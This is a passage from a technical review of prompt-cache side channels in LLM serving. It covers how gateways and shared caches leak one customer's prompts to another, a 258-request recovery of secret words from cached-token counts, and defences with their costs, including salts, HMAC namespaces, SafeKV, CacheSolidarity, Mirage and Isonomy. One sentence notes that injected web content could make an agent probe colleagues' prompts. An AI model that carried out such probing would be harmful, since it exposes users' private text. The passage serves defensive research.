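Here C(10, 5) is the number of ways to choose five trials from ten, and the 2 allows for a split in either direction. A gateway with one provider account can therefore keep its customers apart at this provider by sending a different namespace for each. However, the provider does not promise that the namespace will keep working this way.

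Gateways often lose such a value when they translate requests between formats. Sub2API's general OpenAI connection passed on the same cache key for both customers, and the cache leaked. Its Grok connection created a separate namespace for each customer, and the leak disappeared. LiteLLM dropped the customer's cache key on the interfaces tested. Customers therefore cannot tell from a gateway's name whether it keeps their cache entries separate, because this can depend on which model they call.

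Some gateways forward requests to a second gateway, which can also lose the customer's identity. In one test, the first gateway added a separate identifier for each customer, but the second replaced it with its own, so the customers shared a cache again. They did not share one when the second gateway preserved the identifier. The researchers ran each arrangement only once with a real provider, then used five more prompts on a local test server to confirm that the gateways forwarded the identifiers as expected.

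The researchers also studied a gateway with a pool of two credentials. Two customers' requests shared cached text in all three trials where the gateway used the same credential for both, and in none of the three where it used different ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers recorded which credentials the gateway used but did not control the selection.

Sharing a credential leaks information between customers only if the provider also stores one customer's text and lets another customer's request reuse it. OpenAI caches eligible prompts automatically, while in these tests Anthropic required each request to include a caching instruction. Gemini's automatic cache produced no hits between customers in any valid test. Gemini also offers a cache that customers create explicitly, but four of the five gateways rejected requests to create one. The fifth, LiteLLM, allowed them only after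 the operator had granted permission.

### Recovering an unknown text

Most of these tests show only whether another customer sent a known text. On one gateway in public use, Sun and colleagues also recovered a short text that the program making the guesses did not know. They controlled the victim's account, which sent a known passage followed by eight secret words. Each word came from a list of four, and each was a single token. The number of possible texts was

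4^8 = 65,536 = 2^16

so the secret contained 16 bits of information, less than four random letters. The program relied on cached-token counts for a Grok model and identified all eight words correctly, one after another.

The experiment took 258 requests and about 54 seconds. The victim sent two of the requests and the search used 128. The other 128 repeated the search without the victim's text, to check that the program was not detecting its own cache entries, and no word stood out at any position.

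In 2024, Gu and colleagues could not reliably tell from timing whether one more token matched. The count on this route removed that obstacle because it could rise by one for each matching token. Sun and colleagues did not recover natural language, a password or any real customer's text, and they found no stable setting in which they could recover arbitrary content.

Trials with eight options per word were less successful. In two runs, the correct word stood out at all seven positions they examined. But in each run, one request for a wrong word unexpectedly missed the cache, perhaps because it reached a different machine or the entry had expired. The options were then no longer comparable, so the researchers' preset rules required them to stop. A third run failed its initial check before the program tested any words.

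Many routes also report token counts too coarsely. Of 11 Grok models on one gateway, only one consistently reported single-token differences, and two reported counts in blocks of 128 tokens. In a simulation, the program could identify all 192 test positions when counts were exact, but only 16 or 17 when the service rounded them down to multiples of eight.

With a larger vocabulary of 2,048 possible words at each of eight positions, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. An attacker willing to accept more mistakes could skip many of the checks.

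Sun and colleagues do not count these obstacles as security controls. Providers and gateways choose routing, storage times and rounding for reasons such as speed and billing, and can change them without considering confidentiality. Such a limit would count only if someone enforced it as a security guarantee. In the interrupted runs, for example, the correct word was still visible at every position, and the search failed because of an unrelated cache miss. Even where recovery is impossible, an attacker may be able to test for a known document.

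### More customers than separate caches

A careful operator may still be unable to give every customer a separate cache. Let N be the number of customers and D the number of cache domains that the gateway can obtain from a provider. If

N > D

then at least two customers must share a domain, however the operator assigns them.

D, the number of separate caches a gateway can set up, is often small. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization on its own service, and OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request. A gateway with more than 100 customers can therefore run out of separate caches.

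Suppose the operator spreads customers evenly and N is a multiple of D. The chance that two randomly chosen customers share a domain is

(N/D − 1) / (N − 1)

If 1,000 customers are split evenly across 100 domains, each customer shares a cache with nine of the other 999, or about 0.9%, compared with 100% if they all use one domain. But a hit reveals more in a small group, because it leaves only nine possible senders instead of 999. Sun and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat a leak within a small group as more serious.

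Under this argument, customers must share domains, but a shared domain does not necessarily leak. The argument also includes only boundaries that the provider guarantees. Customers who supply their own keys each bring a separate domain, so the number of domains can grow with the number of customers. An identifier such as DeepSeek's could also remove the limit on domains if the gateway sends a different one for each customer.

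Gateways that redistribute consumer subscriptions have fewer ways to separate their customers. These subscriptions offer no workspaces or projects, so everyone who uses the same one shares a domain. Sun and colleagues consider such redistribution outside the providers' terms, but OpenAI's terms allow a business to build a product on its API and offer it to end users.

### Responsibility between gateway and provider

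Fahey describes a gap in responsibility between providers and gateways. Providers isolate organizations from one another and assume that everyone using an organization's credential belongs to it. Gateways forward requests and may not know how each provider's cache works. A gateway's customers can therefore remain exposed to one another even when the provider and the gateway each do what they consider their job.

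The gateway operator knows who sent each request, but the provider controls the cache, so neither can separate the customers efficiently on its own. Sun and Xiao conclude that whoever knows which requests belong to which customer has to pass that information to the provider. The same applies to an application developer with many users.

A gateway can try to separate its customers by giving each one its own OpenAI cache key. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* warns that after a key changes, the usage report can show a miss even though no physical miss occurred. The keys may therefore separate the reported counts and charges but not the cached computation. An attacker would then have to rely on response times, and Sun and Xiao's measurements suggest this would work well on OpenAI's service only for very long documents.

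OpenRouter separates customers in a cache that it runs itself. Its *Response Caching* describes a store of finished answers in which each customer's key has its own entries. Its *Prompt Caching* covers the providers' caches. It explains how OpenRouter sends a conversation back to the same provider to get more cache hits, and how customers can see their cached-token counts, but it does not discuss whether customers share those caches.

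A setting that limits data retention does not necessarily reduce this risk. Writing for OpenRouter, Clark (2025) argued in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* that short-lived caches do not count as data retention. OpenRouter therefore allows automatic caching on services it lists as having zero data retention, although Google takes a stricter view of its own models. Clark considered whether somebody could reconstruct prompts from the stored keys and values, but not whether one customer could detect another's prompt through ordinary requests.

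Clark's article appeared on October 23, 2025, three weeks before Fahey first contacted OpenRouter about the leak on November 14. Fahey sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was then private. Fahey sent an invitation but received no response. OpenRouter does not appear to have replied publicly to either Fahey's study or *KeyPooling*.

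Fahey recommends that customers with sensitive prompts supply their own provider keys or use the provider directly, although they would lose some of the convenience and pricing benefits that attract people to a gateway.

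## Separate caches for each tenant, and what they cost

Tenants can have separate caches on the same machine. The server can keep all entries in one memory pool and prevent each tenant's requests from matching other tenants' entries.

### How a salt separates cache entries

Because each block's hash takes in the hash of the block before it, vLLM adds a request's cache salt to the hash of the first block only:

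h_1 = H(tokens of block 1, salt)

h_2 = H(h_1, tokens of block 2)

h_3 = H(h_2, tokens of block 3)

Suppose two hospitals send the same 48-token prompt with different salts. The different salts make their first block hashes differ, and because each later hash includes the one before it, all the later hashes differ too. The second hospital's request does not match the first hospital's cache entries, so the server runs prefill again, even though the keys and values would be identical. One salt can cover a person, a company or any other group whose members trust one another.

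This only works if different inputs do not produce the same hash. Since version 0.11, vLLM has defaulted to SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash for which nobody has found such a collision. Operators can choose a faster, non-cryptographic hash instead, but vLLM warns that a collision could then leak private information between tenants.

vLLM's developers introduced the salt in response to the timing leak reported in May 2025, known as CVE-2025-46570. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives it a severity of 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low. According to the components of that score, the attack works over a network but is complex, needs an account and some action by the victim, and exposes only limited information. The score is the same for every server, whether it handles recipes or medical records.

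NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, lists it as patched in version 0.9.0. But the salt is optional, so a security scanner that checks version numbers against these records would pass a server whose tenants all still share one cache.

### Who should choose the salt

The salt is an optional field in each request, and tenants who leave it out share one cache. A long random salt protects a tenant who keeps it secret, since an attacker would have to guess it, but the company's name offers no protection because anyone can send the same name.

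Sun and colleagues tested client-chosen values on five gateways connected to a local stand-in for a provider. Four gateways kept two customers' caches separate when the customers chose different values, but LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the field containing the value. When one customer copied the other's value, the two shared a cache on all five gateways.

They therefore recommend that the gateway ignore the customer's value and compute its own from the customer's login:

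namespace = first 128 bits of HMAC(K; customer, model, provider, policy version)

HMAC is a standard function that combines data with a secret key, here K. The gateway always computes the same namespace for the same customer, but nobody without K can work out another customer's. Including the model and provider prevents reuse between systems that may handle tokens differently. Including the policy version lets the operator replace old values.

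Two customers could receive the same namespace by accident. With N customers and w accepted versions for each, the chance that this happens anywhere is at most

(wN)² / 2^129

For a million customers and two versions, that is about 6 × 10^-27.

Sun and colleagues added this scheme to NewAPI and tested it with OpenAI. When two customers had the same cache key, either by default or because one had copied the other's, the second customer's request hit the first's entry in all three trials of each kind. With the computed namespace, this happened in none of three trials, and customers could still reuse their own entries. With only three trials per condition, the p-value cannot be below 0.10, but the namespace was the only thing that changed and it had the predicted effect every time.

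Even so, this separation is weaker than the one a salt provides in vLLM. The gateway had to put its namespace in OpenAI's cache key field, which OpenAI documented as a way to group requests for routing. A provider can ignore a routing hint when a machine is busy, or change how it uses the hint, without breaking any guarantee. To control access, the provider would have to check the namespace every time it reads or writes an entry, and none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured guaranteed this for a value that customers supply. DeepSeek comes closer, since it documents its user identifier as isolating the cache.

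A gateway that cannot pass on a namespace can write a short random marker into the prompt, which prevents cache matches from that point on. Sun and colleagues consider this a weaker fallback. The marker took up 17 to 24 tokens at the median, and in a set of local tasks, two versions of it reduced the number of correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial with a commercial model showed no such loss.

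Separation also has to hold when something fails. In another local test, Sun and colleagues gave each customer a separate provider credential and made the second customer's credential fail. All five gateways refused the second customer's requests instead of falling back on the first customer's credential. This lowers availability, because a customer whose credential fails gets an error even when another credential would work. The correct settings were also easy to miss. In an early version of the test, one overly broad rule in MetaAPI bypassed the intended restriction.

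### How much reuse crosses between users

vLLM's documentation says that the salt protects users "without compromising performance". That is true of the salt itself, which adds almost nothing to the work of computing a hash. The cost comes from lost cache hits, and it depends on how many of them used to cross between tenants.

Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found very different patterns in three collections of prompts:

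| Dataset | Reuse within a user | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.06% | 25.49% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.47% | 9.45% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.10% |

Separate caches would keep most of the reuse in Multiturn Chat but none in Prompt Multitasks, where every user sent different requests that began the same way as other users' requests.

These figures are weak evidence of how common each pattern is on a real service. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations with no record of who sent them or when. Its split between users must therefore rest on an assumption, probably that each conversation belongs to a different person. The table's caption refers to sessions, while its columns refer to users. If some people contributed several conversations, some of the reuse counted as between users was between one person's own conversations.

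Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, found a different pattern in traffic from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. They analysed timestamped requests with anonymous user identifiers from December 2024 and February 2025. With unlimited memory, 62% of the blocks in consumer traffic and 54% in business traffic could have come from the cache, nearly all of them from the same user's earlier requests. The researchers call hits between users rare but do not give a percentage. They suggest that customers write their own system prompts and seldom use shared templates.

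Reuse within each user came from two sources. Consumers continued their conversations, so each turn repeated the earlier ones. Business customers rarely held conversations, and 97% of the cache hits in their traffic came from single-turn requests. Their programs sent the same system prompt many times, often more than ten times a second.

Separate caches therefore seem to lose the provider little reuse, but a "user" in the business traffic can be a company whose program serves thousands of people. Much of the reuse counted within that company may be between those people, and it would be lost if the company also gave each of them a separate cache.

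The Alibaba traces predate much of the growth in AI agents. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 workloads, including several types of agent. It separated reuse by session (one conversation or task) rather than by user. This overstates how much reuse separate caches for each user would lose, because one user can run many sessions.

The overall hit rate was a poor guide to how many hits would be lost by separating the caches. With unlimited memory, the hit rate was 74% for WildChat, a collection of conversations, and 71% for RAGBench, a set of questions about documents. Most of WildChat's hits came from the same conversation, while all of RAGBench's came from other sessions, mostly because different questions drew on the same documents.

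Agents fixing bugs in the SWE-bench test averaged 47 model calls per task, each repeating the history so far. Only 0.4% of their cache hits came from other sessions, and 99% of those were on the system prompt and tool definitions. But in an Alibaba coding service's traffic, 53% of repeated reads were across sessions.

A larger trace does not settle the question. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents records of 6.12 billion requests to one inference platform. The main fields give the user and the number of cached tokens, but not whose earlier request created the cache entry. Most requests reused either almost nothing or almost everything, so the average effect of separating caches can hide large differences between requests.

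### Slower replies and lower throughput

Chu and colleagues compared SGLang with one shared cache to SGLang with a separate cache for each user. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. A larger model requires more computation for each token it reprocesses. The increase of about 38% cited in the paper's introduction is the top of the range for the larger model.

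The whole reply slows down by less than this. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, decoding took up most of the response time, and separating caches does not affect decoding. For short prompts, even a nearly complete cache hit saved little time, so losing it would add little delay.

Sun and Xiao measured how many requests a busy cluster could handle with a separate cache for each account. In a workload made up mostly of continuing conversations, throughput was 94.5% of its level with full sharing. In a second workload, where more of the reuse came from documents used by several accounts, it was 80.2%.

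A simple calculation explains both results. If the machines only run prefill and are always busy, their throughput depends on the share of tokens they still have to compute:

throughput with separate caches / throughput with sharing ≈ (1 − h_shared) / (1 − h_separate)

Here h_shared and h_separate are the shares of prompt tokens that come from the cache in each case.

| Workload | Cached with full sharing | Cached with separate accounts | Predicted throughput | Measured throughput |
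|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 61.8% | 59.7% | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| More shared documents | 56.8% | 46.1% | 0.801 | 0.802 |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the throughput lost on the three datasets of Chu and colleagues. If their percentages refer to tokens and can be added, throughput would fall to about 0.86 of its original level for Multiturn Chat, 0.73 for ShareGPT and 0.37 for Prompt Multitasks. Servers that also decode would lose less throughput.

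When almost all blocks come from the cache, losing a small share of hits can increase prefill by a much larger share. The SWE-bench agents had a hit rate of 98%, so the server computed only about 2% of blocks. Losing the 0.4% of hits that came from other sessions would raise this to about 2.4%, or roughly a fifth more prefill.

Separate caches also reduce the traffic a service can handle before replies slow down. In Sun and Xiao's document workload, requests began to queue at 70% of the load that full sharing could handle. When the limit on time to first token was 0.75 seconds or more, separate caches for each account allowed 66% to 89% as many requests per second as full sharing. In the conversation workload, they allowed 87% to 99% as many, with limits between 1.25 and 3 seconds.

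Separate caches use more memory because each tenant needs its own copy of any text the tenants have in common. Chen and colleagues give a figure of 144 kibibytes per token for a model with eight billion parameters, so a 6,000-token prefix takes up 0.82 gibibytes, and 1,000 copies take up 824. Each of Sun and Xiao's machines could store 147,200 tokens, or 24 copies of that prefix if it stored nothing else. The server has to move copies that don't fit to slower storage or discard them, in which case tenants start losing cache hits on their own text as well.

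Separate caches need less memory when entries are useful only briefly. In Alibaba's business traffic, 99% of entries stopped being useful within 97 seconds. Wang and colleagues estimate that a cache twice the size of the GPU's memory would come close to the hit rate of an unlimited one. That estimate assumes one cache shared by all users, but hits between users were rare, so giving each user a separate cache should not change the estimate much.

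### What separate caches cost at API prices

For a company that buys model access by the token, the cost of separate caches depends mainly on how often each customer returns. Suppose an application has 1,000 customers, and every prompt begins with the same 6,000 tokens of instructions, followed by 500 private tokens that are new each time. The private tokens cost the ordinary input price. Storing a token in the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary price, and reading it from the cache costs 0.1 times the ordinary price.

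If each customer sends one request and all share a cache, the first request stores the instructions and the other 999 read them. In units of one ordinary input token, the total is

6,000 · 1.25 + 999 · 6,000 · 0.1 + 1,000 · 500 = 1,106,900

With separate caches, every customer has to store the instructions:

1,000 · 6,000 · 1.25 + 1,000 · 500 = 8,000,000

That is 7.2 times as much. The gap narrows when customers send more requests, because they can then read their own entries:

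| Requests per customer | One shared cache | Separate caches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 8.0 million | 7.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 million | 17.9 million | 1.6 |
| 100 | 110 million | 117 million | 1.06 |

With many customers, the ratio is approximately

1 + 1.15 · P / (k · (0.1 · P + S))

where P is the length of the common beginning, S the number of private tokens in each request, and k the number of requests per customer. For this example it comes to 1 + 6.3/k.

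The table assumes each customer's entry lasts until that customer's next request. If the entry lasts five minutes and the customer returns once an hour, every request has to store the instructions again. The ratio then stays at about 7.3 however many requests the customer sends. A shared cache stays in use because another customer usually needs the same text. Where caching is optional, the application could save money by not storing text it doesn't expect to reuse. It would then pay the ordinary price for every token, about 5.9 times the cost of sharing.

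Sun and colleagues modelled the same prices using 5,713 requests from 3,000 real WildChat conversations. They put published instructions for AI agents, 1,553 to 8,523 tokens long, in front of the requests. Full separation multiplied the cost by 2.29 to 3.14. Much of the increase is probably due to the conversations averaging fewer than two requests each. Customers who return more often would spread the cost of storing the instructions over more requests.

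Separation can also make a customer reach its rate limit sooner. Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache towards its limit on input tokens per minute, but it does count tokens that the model has to process again.

### Sharing only the public beginning

Most of this cost comes from recomputing text that is not secret. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only a public beginning that the operator has checked, and separating customers from the first private token onwards. If block m is the first that contains private text, its hash becomes

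h_m = H(h_(m−1), tokens of block m, namespace)

Blocks before m have the same hashes for all customers, while the hashes of all later blocks differ between customers. vLLM's salt cannot currently do this because vLLM adds it to the hash at the first block.

In the model with WildChat conversations, this split cost only 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing, and customers could not reuse any of one another's private tokens. The split has to fall on the boundary between two blocks, because if it falls inside a block, the private tokens in that block become part of the shared cache.

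The operator also has to decide correctly what is public. Sun and colleagues would share only fixed templates that the operator has registered, and treat everything else as private by default. Private content includes instructions written for one user, retrieved documents, tool output, and details such as the user's working directory. A template that inserts a customer's name halfway through is public only up to the name.

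A hit on the shared part still reveals that somebody recently used the template. That matters little when thousands of people use it, as with the published instructions of a popular coding agent, but it would matter if only one or two customers did. An operator should therefore not register a template as public just because its text contains no secrets.

The cost estimate is calculated from token prices, not measured on a running service. It leaves out the extra memory and the requests that fail when the gateway cannot confirm a customer's identity. A provider would also have to support a namespace that starts partway through a prompt.

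### Leaks between members of one account

All of these schemes protect tenants from one another, but they don't protect users within the same tenant from each other. Sun and Xiao tested this with separate caches for each account on a cluster of two machines. The attacker used the victim's account and had eight candidate texts of 7,168 tokens, one of which was the beginning of the victim's prompt. The attacker used timing to identify the right one in 27.7% of trials, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. A similar attack succeeded in 28.3% of trials without separate caches, so separating accounts made no measurable difference against an attacker who shared the victim's account.

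The attacker still guessed wrong in most trials and already had the full text of every candidate. But the test used only response times, not cached-token counts, which are a clearer signal.

Trust between members of an account was a reasonable assumption when a person wrote each request and read each reply, but Sun and Xiao argue that AI agents have weakened that assumption. An agent sends many requests that nobody reviews, and a malicious web page or document can contain instructions that make the agent probe for other prompts in the account. Someone who steals an access key can do the same, so the theft can expose colleagues' prompts as well as increase the owner's bill.

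An operator can close this gap by using smaller cache domains. The strictest option is a new salt for every request, which prevents all reuse. For the conversation workload, Sun and Xiao's figures imply that this would reduce throughput to about 38% of its level with full sharing.

Using a separate salt for each conversation should reduce throughput far less. In that workload, 89% of the reusable tokens came from the same conversation, so about 55% of all prompt tokens could still come from the cache. By the same formula, throughput would be about 85% of its level under full sharing, though Sun and Xiao did not test this. The application would have to choose the salts and keep them unpredictable.

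## Keeping the cache shared while hiding or limiting the leak

A salt prevents leaks by making the server recompute text it has already cached. Other defences keep one cache for all tenants. Some of these refuse only the hits that look dangerous. Others allow hits but have to hide every trace of them, including in the reply time and the bill.

### Matching and counting in larger units

To hinder token-by-token recovery, Song and colleagues tested a server that shares at least four tokens at a time. This adds little computation, since the server recomputes at most three matching tokens per request. The attack still recovered 49.0%, down from 91.5%, but needed roughly twice as many queries.

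Matching in larger units protects free text much better. Addagada calculates that a block of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 has about 10^83 possible contents. But if the attacker knows the wording of a form and lacks only an eight-digit account number, there are 10^8 possibilities, whatever the block size. Checking whether one number is in the cache takes a single request. Larger units therefore give little protection to forms, and almost none against someone who already has a document and wants to know whether another tenant sent it.

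Reporting cached tokens in larger units has similar limits. Rounding counts down to multiples of eight blocked most of the recovery that Sun and colleagues simulated, but a hit on a document of several thousand tokens would still be obvious. Rounding also leaves reply times unchanged, and an exact bill would reveal the unrounded count.

### Sharing only text that passes a check

SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, marks every new cache entry as private. The tenant who created it can reuse it at once, but other tenants get a miss. Up to three checks then run in the background, so that nobody has to wait for them:

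1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses, identity numbers and an operator's list of forbidden words.
2. A language model with one billion parameters looks for private information that the rules missed.
3. If that model is unsure, the much larger model that serves the customers examines the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

Other tenants can reuse the entry only if it passes. According to Chu and colleagues, the probability that a private entry becomes shared is

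P = α_1 · α_2 · α_3

Here α_1 is the share of private entries that the rules miss. The other two are the shares that the second and third checks miss among the private entries that got past the earlier checks.

In tests in four languages, the rules were right 37% to 39% of the time and the small model about 97%. On longer prompts, where a detail was private only because of its context, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%. The strongest serving models stayed above 90%. If these accuracies are detection rates, a private entry of this harder kind would become shared with a probability of about

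0.61 · 0.5 · 0.1 ≈ 3%

This figure is rough because the rates come from different prompts. It also assumes the third check examines everything the second missed. If the small model is confidently wrong, the third check never runs, and the probability rises to about 30%.

As a further safeguard, a monitor divides the number of different users of each shared entry by the number of hits, and makes the entry private again if the pattern looks like probing. In one test, hits and misses were easy to tell apart until the monitor reacted, and nearly indistinguishable afterwards. However, the paper describes the trigger in two conflicting ways. In one passage, the trigger is a high ratio on an entry that previously had few users, and in another it is a persistently low ratio.

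With SafeKV, the attacker failed to distinguish cache hits from misses in more than 94% of the periods tested, averaged over several models. SafeKV handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. According to the paper's abstract, SafeKV reduces the extra time to first token by up to 40.58%, but some individual results are better. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, the first token took 118% longer with separate caches than with full sharing, and 34% longer with SafeKV.

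When all users had the same system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, sharing only that prompt was slightly faster than SafeKV. An operator who already knows which text is public may therefore not need a classifier.

Pennas and colleagues, who developed a competing defence, tested their own version of SafeKV because the original code is not public. SafeKV struggled when the small model ran on the same A100 as a 13-billion-parameter serving model. Its check took 2.6 seconds on average, and some entries left the cache before passing it. With a larger serving model and a separate GPU for the checks, SafeKV came much closer to full sharing.

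About 3% of prompts contained secrets that no check detected. Examples included an email address spelled out in words and a remark by someone who worked in a city's only bakery.

Addagada's KVGov starts from separate caches, with a salt for each customer that the server computes from a secret key. To recover some of the lost reuse, Addagada proposes adding the salt only at the first block with private content. This is the same idea as sharing only a public beginning, which Sun and colleagues also proposed. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds. The measured times were 149.6 milliseconds without a cache and 32.8 with everything cached, so the split would keep

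(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 93%

of the time saved. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to 63%.

Those two measurements come from a real server, but Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. In one of the simulated attacks, a hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss takes 50. The salt accounted for the entire fall in the attacks' success, as it had to, because requests with different salts cannot match. The simulation therefore adds little evidence beyond the design.

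KVGov also requires a way to find the first private block. If a scan for personal information does this, KVGov has the same weakness as SafeKV. A salt cannot protect a semantic cache, because it does not make two questions less similar. To protect one, the operator would have to give each customer a separate index of stored questions.

### Blocking reuse after a second user appears

CacheSolidarity, a defence by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cache block and checks for reuse by anyone else, without assessing the text.

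Suppose Ann sends a prompt made up of blocks A, B and C, and Ben then sends A, B and D. The server reuses A and B for Ben and flags B as the point where the two users' prompts diverged. If a third user sends A, B and C, the server reuses A and B but computes C again, so the third user cannot tell that Ann sent C. Ann and Ben can each still reuse their own whole prompt.

If the third user had sent A, B and C before Ben's request, all three blocks would have been hits, and the server would have flagged the prefix only afterwards. The system therefore does not protect a secret that an attacker guesses correctly on the first try. Nor does it protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. Pennas and colleagues prove that in all other cases an attacker's hits and misses do not depend on the contents of other users' entries. They note that closing either gap would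 turn the system into ordinary separate caches.

The CacheSolidarity paper uses four public collections of prompts to estimate how often the gaps matter. A language model guessed the secret on its first attempt in 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts, and at most 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block. By this measure, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts, compared with 97.0% for the paper's version of SafeKV.

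These figures concern secrets that an attacker has to guess. Someone who has a copy of a contract does not need to guess its text, so their first request can be enough to test whether another tenant sent it. Sun and Xiao tried to detect long known texts under CacheSolidarity and found no signal. But the texts in their test began with a 512-token template that ordinary users had already shared. The server had flagged the end of the template before the attacker's request arrived, so the test did not cover texts with nothing flagged before the attacker's first request.

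CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. On average, it came within 5% to 10% of full sharing. Its bookkeeping took 0.007 milliseconds per request. The workloads were artificial, with ten users and 1,000 requests. In one of them, users never repeated their own prompts, so separate caches produced no hits. The advantage would be much smaller with traffic like Alibaba's, where nearly all reuse was within one user's requests.

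The system can also switch itself off when hits and misses take similar times, for example under heavy load. In one test, no attacks succeeded when hit and miss times had to overlap by more than about 60% before the system switched off. However, the switch depends only on the time to first token of the requests that hit or miss. On a busy server, an attacker may learn little from that time but still detect a hit from cached-token counts or from the delay of other requests in the queue. An operator would have to close those channels separately or leave the protection on.

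### Delaying replies after a second guess

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) criticize defences that classify text. If the classifier misses a secret, the cache exposes it completely, and if the classifier is too cautious, ordinary users lose the benefit of caching. These defences also don't take the attacker's behaviour into account. To recover an unknown text, an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which most users have no reason to do.

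Mirage therefore keeps a score for each user and each sensitive beginning. With the default settings, a new continuation changes the score to

new score = old score · 0.995^t + 1

Here t is the number of seconds since the last request. The server answers normally while the score is at most 1, so the first continuation gets a fast reply if it hits the cache. A second one soon afterwards raises the score to almost 2 and starts a lockdown. Repeating the same text adds nothing. If the user stops at a score of 2, the lockdown ends after

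ln(2) / −ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

During a lockdown, the server holds the first token, for hits and misses alike, until about 97% of recent misses would have produced theirs, plus a safety margin. It delays the rest of the reply by the same amount, because otherwise the next few tokens would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The server also shuffles the order of replies to requests that arrive together.

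Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on up to 92.4%, 59.4% and 81.8% of their targets. With Mirage, these figures fell to 0.2%, 0.4% and zero.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of requests an attacker needs. Leaving out a small allowance for errors, it is

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

Here H is the number of bits in the secret, N is the number of unprotected guesses, each of which counts as one bit, and δ is the advantage that remains during a lockdown. With one unprotected guess, a 16-bit secret and a δ of 0.06, the attacker needs at least 251 requests.

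The proof assumes that the server recognizes the beginning as sensitive and counts all the guesses together, that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing that the first token did not, and that the first-token times of hits and misses differ by at most δ.

The first assumption brings back part of the problem that Yan and Zhang criticize, because Mirage does not monitor text it classifies as public. Its prototype recognizes sensitive text with word lists and patterns. Mirage's designers recommend that operators treat everything as sensitive by default and exempt only known templates. This is safer than relying on a classifier to find every secret, and it adds little delay because monitored requests stay fast until a lockdown.

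The third assumption depends on measurement. The δ estimate of 0.06 comes from a classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used the timing of every token reached 0.56 to 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter model, which the same conversion would turn into a δ of 0.12 to 0.26. Some of this may be noise, since the measure counts deviations from chance in either direction, but 0.06 is not a safe upper limit.

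The limit also offers little protection for known documents. Learning whether a particular contract is in the cache takes at most one bit, which the unprotected first guess can supply. Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's rules on traffic from their own machines. They could not detect hits during a lockdown, but the first request from each account still gave an advantage of 0.24. Someone with several accounts would get an unprotected guess from each.

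Yan and Zhang argue that an attacker who waits out each lockdown would fail because the victim's entry would leave the cache in the meantime. But some providers keep entries for hours, so the default lockdown of 138 seconds would be far too short. These providers would have to make the score fall much more slowly, as Yan and Zhang advise for entries that last longer.

Mirage adds little delay for ordinary users. The median time to first token for a first visit to a sensitive text was 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without a defence, though it rose to 418 under attack. When 64 tenants sent prompts beginning with the same sensitive text, at 16 requests per second, the first token took 611 milliseconds with Mirage and 542 without a defence. With separate caches it took 1,858, because recomputing the text for each tenant overloaded the GPU.

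Legitimate users of a popular document can look like an attacker if the server counts their requests together. In one such test, Mirage delayed 93% of ordinary requests, though by only about 60 milliseconds each. Counting each user's requests separately removed these delays in a simulation, but it also gives every account its own first guess.

### Why noise and fixed delays give up much of the benefit

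Mirage delays only suspicious requests. To protect every request, including the first, a server could add a random delay to each cache hit or hold all replies until a fixed time.

Both add long delays because the time a miss takes varies so much. If most misses take half a second but some take three seconds, a hit that always takes half a second still stands out. To imitate misses reliably, the server has to delay many hits almost as long as the slowest misses. Chu and colleagues cite a study in which caching reduced the time to first token by up to 73%, and note that such delays would remove most of that gain. The server would still save computation.

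Sun and Xiao applied several rules for delaying the first token to recorded traffic from two machines, looking for the smallest delay that brought the upper limit on an attacker's advantage down to 0.10. Releasing every first token four seconds after the request arrived, or later if it was not ready, added 1.78 seconds on average. Adjusting the release time to the current load reduced the added delay to 0.83 seconds.

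Delaying only the hits did not reach the target at any setting tested. Random noise came closest, with an upper limit of 0.124. Some rules made short hits easier to detect, because the delayed hits arrived later than misses would have.

A single fixed time is wasteful because it ignores information the server has about each request, such as the length of the prompt and the work already queued. The server can use this information to estimate how long the request would have taken without the cache hit.

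### Releasing the reply when a miss would have been ready

Sun and Xiao's Isonomy compares each request with its "miss twin", the same request arriving at the same moment, with the same other traffic, but missing the cache. When a request hits the cache, the server still saves the work but holds the first token until the twin's would have been ready.

By default, Isonomy hides every hit, including one on an earlier request from the same account. An application can group requests that don't need to be protected from one another, such as the turns of a conversation. Hits within the group then visibly speed up replies, while hits on entries from outside it stay hidden.

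Routing can also reveal a hit, so Isonomy's front end first chooses a machine for the twin using only the current load and the entries visible to the request's group. A hidden hit therefore cannot affect that choice. The real request may still run on the machine that holds the text, but the twin's machine determines when the reply leaves.

In prediction mode, the server works out which steps the twin would have needed and estimates how long each would have taken:

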